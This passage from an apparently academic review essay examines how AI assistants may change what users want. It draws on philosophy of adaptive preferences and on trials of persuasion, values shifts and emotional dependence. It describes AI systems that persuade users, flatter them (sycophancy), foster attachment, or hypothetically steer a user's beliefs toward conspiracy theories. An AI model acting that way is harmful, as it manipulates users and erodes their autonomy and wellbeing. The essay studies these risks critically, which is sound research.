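Philosophers were asking which changes of mind should count long before AI assistants existed. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he lost interest in them because he believes he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the basis of his preferences. Elster calls preferences that form in this way adaptive.

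Nadia's case only partly fits. She could always have called her sister, who would presumably have answered. Nadia took an easier option when it appeared, and her wants changed to match her new habits. Still, if the arrangement led her to like quiet evenings, the fact that she likes them is weak evidence that the arrangement was good for her.

Not every adapted preference deserves this suspicion. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who learns to love swimming isn't fooling herself. One way to separate good cases from bad is to ask whether the person knew what was happening. Alice is deliberately changing her own character if she asks her assistant to help her stop craving fast food, but if it quietly soothes away her worries, it is changing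 her without her knowledge. This test would help developers, who can tell users what a product is designed to do. It helps less in Nadia's case, because there was no plan that anyone could have disclosed.

The example of Derek the poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Parfit asks whether past desires still give us reasons to act. He noticed that we want some things only on the condition that we still want them later. If I want to swim tonight, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. But a young man may want to become a poet even if he later stops wanting to. Most people think that once he has lost this ambition, it gives him no reason to write poems. Parfit argued that anyone who agrees can't also hold that the timing of a desire makes no difference to its importance.

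Whether anything has gone wrong for Nadia depends on this distinction. If in January she wanted to talk to her sister for as long as they both enjoyed it, nothing has gone wrong. But she may have wanted to stay close even if she later stopped caring, as original Bob wants to avoid conspiracy theories even if he comes to love them. The assistant could not tell from her conversations about tax which of these she wanted.

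L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. The usual example is having a child. You can't know what it will be like for you until you do it, and it may change what you care about, so you can't simply work out which option best serves your values. Tomašev and colleagues use Paul's work to argue against holding people to their current values, since doing so could keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

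Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks such choices can be rational. He wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, as Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. His answer is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and to choose by a weighted average of their values. Suppose original Bob gets weight w and the believer gets 1 − w. The ten steps of conspiracy theories then score

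−1,000w + 1,000(1 − w) = 1,000(1 − 2w)

This is positive whenever original Bob has less than half the weight, so the result depends on how the weights are set. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights can be cleanly separated from the scores, since original Bob's −100 may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist one day. Pettigrew was also writing about people who choose for themselves, whereas an assistant that can create new selves in its user could create a majority in its own favour.

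Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about a well-known test for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. A nudge passes the test if the people it steers judge that it left them better off. But if the nudge changed their values, they may approve only because of that change, and the case of the believing Bob would pass easily. In response, Pettigrew proposes a test that requires people to approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this idea to a long series of actions, but it is stricter, because each self judges by its own preferences alone. Pettigrew lets a person give some weight to the values she holds at other times, so Nadia in January could take some account of her December values.

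### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change what people want and propose to limit how much. They call this constraint bounded influence. It compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which stands for how the person would otherwise have developed:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

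E_π[θ_t] is the person's expected preferences at step t under the policy, and d measures the distance between two sets of preferences. The budget B limits the total of these distances up to the last step, T, and δ_max limits each one. For example, suppose Nadia's wish for her sister's company, scored from 0 to 10, would have stayed at 8 without the assistant but falls by half a point a month with it. With δ_max = 3, the assistant exceeds the limit on each distance in the seventh month, when the gap reaches 3.5. With B = 20, it exceeds the budget in the ninth month, when the monthly gaps add up to 22.5.

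Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch, and the formula doesn't quite work as they intend. δ_max limits the distance from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It therefore allows a shift of 3 points overnight but not one of 4 points over ten years. A lasting change also uses up budget at every step, so a love of reading that began with an assistant's suggestion could use more of it than a brief, intense obsession. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it treats a 2% chance of a drastic change as a small change.

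Whether the constraint blocks good change depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline for a maths student is no teaching, an assistant that leads her to love the subject may violate the constraint. If the baseline is a good tutor, the same assistant may be well within it. But the constraint limits distance from the baseline in any direction, so an assistant that inspired the student far more than the tutor would have could violate it, just as one that put her off maths could.

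Therapy raises the same difficulty. For someone with a drinking problem, minimal intervention may mean that he goes on drinking, so recovery would count as a large and suspect influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A developer could use a human therapist as the baseline, but that choice assumes that the drinker ought to recover. Choosing baselines this way would also let the developer treat Diana and Bob differently, by comparing her assistant with a human trainer and his with no assistant. The constraint therefore leaves the hard moral judgement to whoever picks the baseline. Other people can at least see that choice and dispute it, which they couldn't do if the assumption were hidden.

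Bounded influence is one of the proposal's five constraints. Another, "epistemic integrity", applies more directly to Bob. It forbids a system from increasing the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Promoting conspiracy theories would usually break this rule, but a nudge to exercise would not necessarily do so. Nadia's assistant would comply, since it told her nothing false.

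Kanwal and Tran do not say how to set the baseline and the budget, or who should set them. A developer that earns more from heavier use has a motive to choose generous limits, or a baseline in which people already rely on a rival's assistant. A regulator has less of a motive to do this, but would have to set limits for millions of people whose lives would have gone differently without an assistant. Users could set their own limits, which respects their autonomy and works well until their preferences change and they want to revise the limits. For example, the original Bob would set the budget for conspiracy theories at zero, but would ask for more once he believed them.

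## Measured changes in what users want

Bob and Nadia are fictional, so their cases show only that an assistant could change what people want. Researchers have since looked for such changes in real users. They have found changes in people's opinions, in whom they would choose to confide in and, briefly, in their values. Most of these changes are small or fade quickly, and it is often unclear whether people want something new or have found a better way to get what they already wanted.

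### Whom people choose to confide in

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had about 1,700 Americans recall an important emotional experience from the past month. About two-thirds said they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot than with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these preferences. Participants texted with their partner for five minutes, knowing whether it was a chatbot or a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The chatbot and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive.

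Afterwards, participants chose between an AI companion and a human stranger for their next important experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both in people who had first asked for the AI and in those who had first asked for a human.

Judging by the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, five minutes with a chatbot did little to draw people away from each other. Among the people who got the AI, 67.7% had wanted it beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those who got a human, the share preferring the AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. Their ratings of how non-judgmental a human listener would be rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. This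 before-and-after comparison is rougher than the randomised one, partly because the human option changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger", though the new wording probably made the human less attractive.

Some people who had wanted a human chose the AI after talking with it, even though they found it no more empathetic or enjoyable than people in the other group found their human listeners. But all the participants chose right after the conversation, and the human option was a stranger on a survey site, who is less appealing than a friend.

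The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lasted longer and left the human option open. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and also to one of three kinds of conversation: set personal topics, set non-personal topics, or anything they liked. This made nine groups. Besides loneliness and emotional dependence, the trial measured whom people would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". On the first and last days they could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could tick more than one. Shi and colleagues analysed the answers:

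| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Choice of the AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, but did not rise in the non-personal group, so daily use alone doesn't explain the shift. The open-ended result matters most for ordinary assistants. Only 9.6% of that group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet their choice of the AI rose almost as much. A small amount of personal conversation may therefore be enough to cause the shift.

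Only the personal group showed a statistically clear fall in choosing humans, and nearly three-quarters of that group still chose a human at the end. The personal group was also 11 points more inclined towards AI on day one than the non-personal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and uneven losses may have made the groups less alike. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found the effect, but this adjustment doesn't remove every difference between the groups.

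People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. The odds roughly doubled for each standard deviation increase in validation. This is a correlation, and existing preferences could explain it, since someone who already likes confiding in a chatbot will tell it more about their feelings and so give it more to validate.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, tested whether an assistant has more influence when it has personal information about its user. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

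Repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session. They also felt closer to it, by about 0.15 points a session, with no detectable difference between versions. Both personalised versions initially made people less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, but the gap narrowed over the week.

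Users of the memory version and the unpersonalised version became less comfortable during the trial with asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Users of the questionnaire version did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the subject matter. Five days of discussing boundaries and strained relationships might put people off asking their friends for advice, even if a person led the discussion.

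### How much preferences change anyway

A comparison group matters because people's preferences change even without an assistant. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to build a test of whether AI models notice such changes. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences analyzed, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people don't fill in a questionnaire the same way twice. If researchers followed assistant users for three months without a comparison group, they would still find many changed preferences, and could easily mistake the effects of a new job for effects of the assistant.

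Over a longer period, what people want from AI seems fairly stable. In 2023, for a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote short statements of how they would like AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues recruited 530 of them again for *PRISM-X* (2026). Daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, mostly lightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

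This is only partly reassuring, because it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself, and about two-thirds of the original group did not take part again. The statements were also too general to reveal many of the changes that matter. If Nadia had written that an assistant should be accurate and polite, she could still agree with that after she had stopped calling her sister.

Kirk and colleagues trained versions of a Llama model on the ratings from 2023, which made them more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a personal bond. The same participants preferred these versions to the original in blind conversations, and they rated more sycophantic replies higher even after the researchers accounted for length. Training on people's choices can therefore move an assistant away from what they say they want, even when their stated preferences haven't changed.

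### Opinions and values

Experiments on opinions can detect influence more easily, because researchers can choose a direction and see whether people move that way. An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

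Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that biased autocomplete moved people's attitudes towards its position, and that warning them before or afterwards did not help. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, and people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. About three-quarters of participants given the assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

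Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. In its experiments, people in the UK discussed a policy for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

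The researchers then contacted participants again five to ten months later. Effects are in percentage points of agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political:

| Persuader | Straight after | 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect on opinions was small but statistically detectable (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' effect was not detectable. About a seventh of the original effect of one conversation with this very persuasive AI remained. In a separate experiment, the AI raised much more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People who use an assistant every day have many conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the small lasting effects add up. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset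 in which people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, could help researchers study this.

Chatbots can also change users' moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups had fallen from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on the rule-based measure, and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the consequence-based one. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, which seems an understatement for the rule-based measure, where the difference fell by about 40%.

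*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found no fading in people's changed moral judgements after two weeks, but only 47 people returned. The chatbot's arguments moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, making harsh judgements milder and mild ones harsher. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again, and a comparison that averages high and low ratings together can hide the drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Two weeks is still too short to call a change lasting, since much of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had gone within a year.

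In all these experiments, the researchers set up the AI to favour a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked a dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a thinking partner without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed set of considerations produced by the same three models. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire on how much they prioritised different values.

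Participants who had talked to an assistant put more weight on personal interests, relative to duties and other people, than those who had only read. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the assistant, and came mostly from values such as achievement and status. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. But a brief shift can have permanent results if someone makes a decision while it lasts, such as sending an angry email or resigning from a job.

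### Learning about a tool or being changed by it

People's choices can change because they have learned something or because they want something different. Someone who tries a new route to work and keeps using it has probably learned that it is faster, and still wants to arrive on time. Similarly, when Nadia began taking her tax questions to an assistant, she had learned that it answered quickly and well. But when she lost interest in talking to her sister, what she wanted had changed. Both changes would appear in a record of her choices as more questions for the assistant and fewer for her sister, so researchers need to measure something besides choices to tell them apart.

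In their five-minute experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people what they believed about AI and human listeners. After talking to the AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who talked to a human found their listener less judgmental than expected, and their choices moved towards humans. We would expect these results if people's wants had stayed the same and they had learned something about an unfamiliar kind of listener. Participants had also rated how important qualities such as support and confidentiality were to them. Asking this again afterwards would have helped show whether the conversation had also changed what they cared about.

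Learning can explain much of the 28-day result too. People in the non-personal group learned little about how well ChatGPT handles personal problems, and they became no more inclined to bring it any. It is harder to explain this way why participants chose humans less often. They could tick both options, so discovering that a chatbot listens well gave them no reason to stop ticking humans. Perhaps some ticked only their favourite, in which case learning would explain the drop too. Or perhaps some had come to want human company less when they were upset. The survey results can't show which explanation is right.

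Akbulut and colleagues found signs of changes that go beyond learning about a tool. After five days with a chatbot, many participants were less comfortable asking their friends for advice, though they had probably learned little about those friends in that time. Participants' agreement that it is acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots rose by 0.47 points, and their agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with them rose by 0.74. These judgements about how people should live are closer to values than ratings of usefulness are. Every group in the trial used AI, so the trial is poorly suited to showing that the chatbot caused these changes.

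The values experiment by Rahman and colleagues better separates a change in priorities from a response to new information. Its questionnaire was about participants' own priorities, so learning that an assistant is useful gave them no reason to change their answers. Both groups also saw considerations from the same models, although a live conversation may have raised different points. This is fairly good evidence that participants' priorities really changed, but the change faded by the next task.

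A change of opinion can be a kind of learning, if the person has found out something true. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people tended to feel they had learned most from the versions of an AI that shifted attitudes most (r = 0.85). But how much they felt they had learned did not predict what they then did, such as signing a petition. The feeling of learning is also a poor guide to actual learning. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion, and with a sense of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims were. Biased autocomplete's influence looks even less like learning, because the same suggestions had less effect when people only read them.

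Learning about a tool can also lead people to want different things later. Nadia learned something true about her assistant, and it gave her a good reason to stop asking her sister about tax. Over the following months, the sisters had less and less reason to talk, and what Nadia wanted changed. The 28-day trial was too short to measure this later change, and the two-year follow-up measured what people wanted from AI, not how much they still wanted to see each other.

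## Emotional dependence on an assistant

Nadia wanted less of her sister's company over time, but she never needed her assistant for comfort. Some people do need one for comfort and would be upset to lose it. A distinction from addiction research helps explain how someone could come to need an assistant even while enjoying the conversations less than before.

### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. People mostly want what they like, but they can also want something they barely enjoy. A smoker may get little pleasure from the fifteenth cigarette of the day and still walk through the rain to buy another packet. According to a theory of addiction by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, repeated drug use makes the brain react more and more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it,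 so the craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or fades. It is also common, and harmless, to like something without wanting more of it. Someone can love a concert and feel no urge to go to another for a year.

Thumbs-up ratings mostly measure how much users like using an assistant, while return visits mostly measure how much they want to use it. Developers can treat both as signs of satisfaction only if liking and wanting rise and fall together.

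### A month with warmer and cooler assistants

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk to an AI for a month. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the PRISM-X follow-up, ran the project with colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Its two trials had 3,534 British participants in total. In a survey beforehand, a third of those in the main trial said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

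The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the AI was. A relationship-seeking reply might include jokes, claims to have feelings or experiences, personal disclosures, or signs of being invested in the user. To control the dose, they used a steering vector. When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the words so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with one that kept its distance. From these they trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

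steered activations = original activations + λv

The multiplier λ is the dose, and the trials used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Users can talk a model out of its instructions, which is a drawback of simply telling it to be warm. In one test, simulated users asked the AI midway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given their personality by instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The steering vector also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from flattery.

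In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier sessions. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

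Most of the results compare the two warm versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) with the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1). In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cool ones had risen by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Participants never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. People who rate replies for training usually compare them in a single conversation. A developer who did the same here would have overestimated the later appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

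The AI's memory of earlier sessions made no difference to how much people liked it. People found warm versions more personalised than cool ones, even when the warm versions had no memory.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warmer versions (p = 0.045). Over the same month, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. At the end of the month, users of the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single warm conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.

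Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose access altogether. Someone can be sad to lose something for good without having craved it day to day. A steady rise would therefore have been stronger evidence that people came to want the assistant more over time.

### The goodbye test and the 23%

People may exaggerate or play down their feelings in a questionnaire, so Kirk and colleagues also tested their participants' behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 points against 35.9).

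Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye to an AI they had just met. That comparison is rough because people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. The warm versions did not produce more goodbyes than the cool ones overall, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. About 16% of them felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

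Kirk and colleagues also worked out whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month, using engagement and likeability ratings for liking and separation distress for wanting:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. But wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. A tiny rise in wanting and a tiny fall in liking are also enough to put someone in this group.

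The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be in the riskier group for one more person to show the pattern. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number is 23 for warm versions against cool ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%), and also 23 for personal topics against policy debates. It is 11, a difference of about 9 points, for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version against people who discussed policy with a cool one. Discussing personal matters with a warm version is the closest the trial comes to real AI companionship. "Harm" here means a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis.

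### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future AI companionship were all highest at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, and lower at the maximum, λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that gushes, or talks about a childhood it never had, may put people off in the same way. The steered model's replies remained coherent at the maximum, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop. The study tested only five levels of warmth, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

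Ordinary assistants may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28. Newer models may be more or less relationship-seeking.

Developers may therefore have less commercial reason to build very warm assistants than moderately warm ones, because users dislike very warm ones. A developer who tuned an assistant's warmth to maximize user ratings would end up near the level that also makes users most attached to it, even without intending to.

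### No gain in wellbeing

Growing attachment isn't bad in itself. In a good friendship or marriage, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens, and both people are better off for it. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar benefit using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. They combined the results into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

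The warm versions did not measurably improve users' emotional or social health compared with the cool versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but a very small average effect. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the lift shrank over the month.

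People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have hurt them, because they did about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal talks took up time people could have spent on something that did them more good. But the two groups come from separate trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The policy group's estimated gain of 0.09 also has a published interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

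### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, discussed in the previous section, mainly measured psychosocial outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

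In the revised version of the paper, neither the assigned mode nor the assigned kind of conversation significantly affected these outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent chatting. That adjustment is risky because the mode changed how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and expressive-voice users 6.2. Comparing text and voice users who both spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups alike.

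The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a small one. After the first week, the average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people had little dependence for any version to reduce. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but because everyone used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

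The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time using the assistant were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end of the trial, showed more problematic use, and spent less time with other people. The heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day.

Participants chose to spend those extra minutes, so this is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people chat more and stay lonely. The adjustment doesn't account for changes during the trial, such as a marriage breaking down and leaving someone both lonelier and keener to chat. Dependence could also cause the long sessions. To test causation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk for longer or shorter periods, which is harder to enforce than assigning them to text or voice. Twenty-eight minutes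 a day is also short compared with the hours that some users spend, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

### Five weeks of asking assistants for support

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study of ordinary commercial products, which Microsoft researchers and their colleagues ran in the summer of 2024. They asked one group to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about topics such as stress, relationships and health. A comparison group carried on using AI and the internet as usual. The researchers deliberately recruited many lonely people and many with a mental health condition. The study was completed by 89 people in the active group and 60 in the comparison group.

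Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. These changes are relative to each person's first answer on a five-point scale, so moving from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% rise. One person had cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT, but on average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached. At the end, 40% of the active group agreed that they felt attached.

Dependence hardly differed between the groups. The active group's score rose 0.7 points less than the comparison group's (95% interval from about −12 to +10). At the end, 13 of the 89 active users (15%) and 9 of the 60 others (15%) had at least one of five symptoms, such as withdrawal or loss of control. Active users were more likely to call AI a primary source of emotional support, but no more likely to say it had reduced their time with friends and family.

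This suggests that people can become attached to an assistant within weeks without becoming dependent on it, but the study is too small to establish that. The interval for the difference in attachment runs from 2 to 64 points. Chandra and colleagues made 20 such comparisons between the groups, and about one would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The attachment result (p = 0.035) could be that one, while an increase in how empathetic people found AI (p < 0.001) is much more secure. The instructions also listed trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI as an option, so some participants may have reported attachment because the researchers seemed to expect it.

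### How common emotional dependence is

Trials are a poor way to find out how many ordinary users are dependent, because they recruit volunteers and tell them how to use the product. OpenAI has looked for signs of dependence in its own records, in a platform analysis that Phang and colleagues published alongside the 28-day trial. A language model searched more than 3 million ChatGPT voice conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user expressing loneliness or the assistant using a pet name, and no person read the conversations. The analysis compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The cues were generally more common in the power users' conversations.

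In a November 2024 survey of 4,076 people from the two groups, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The sample may be unrepresentative because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones.

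Phang and colleagues also compared voice with text in about 400,000 conversations, and found that most of the cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice. Voice might encourage emotional talk, or people who want emotional talk might choose voice. For dependence, the 28-day trial gives some support to the second explanation, because people randomly assigned to voice did not end up more dependent than those assigned to text.

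OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of all users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

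OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such estimates a lot. For example, suppose 0.1% of users have the problem, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.15% of users (0.08% + 0.07%), and nearly half of those will be false alarms. The estimate could also miss many real cases, since a person who is distressed whenever ChatGPT is unavailable may never say so in a chat. It covers only one week, so the share of people who have the problem at some point in a year is probably higher.

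OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. With ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users, the same share would be 1.8 million people. But OpenAI has since retrained its models to discourage this kind of reliance, so the share may have changed.

Kirk and colleagues signed up 2,028 people for their main trial. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, a random sample of that many ChatGPT users would contain about three people with this level of attachment, so the trial's averages could not show what happens to such people. The trial's 23% is compatible with OpenAI's 0.15% because the 23% includes anyone whose enjoyment fell and whose sadness rose, even slightly, while the 0.15% is meant to count people whose attachment is already interfering with their lives.

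### Whether "addiction" is the right word

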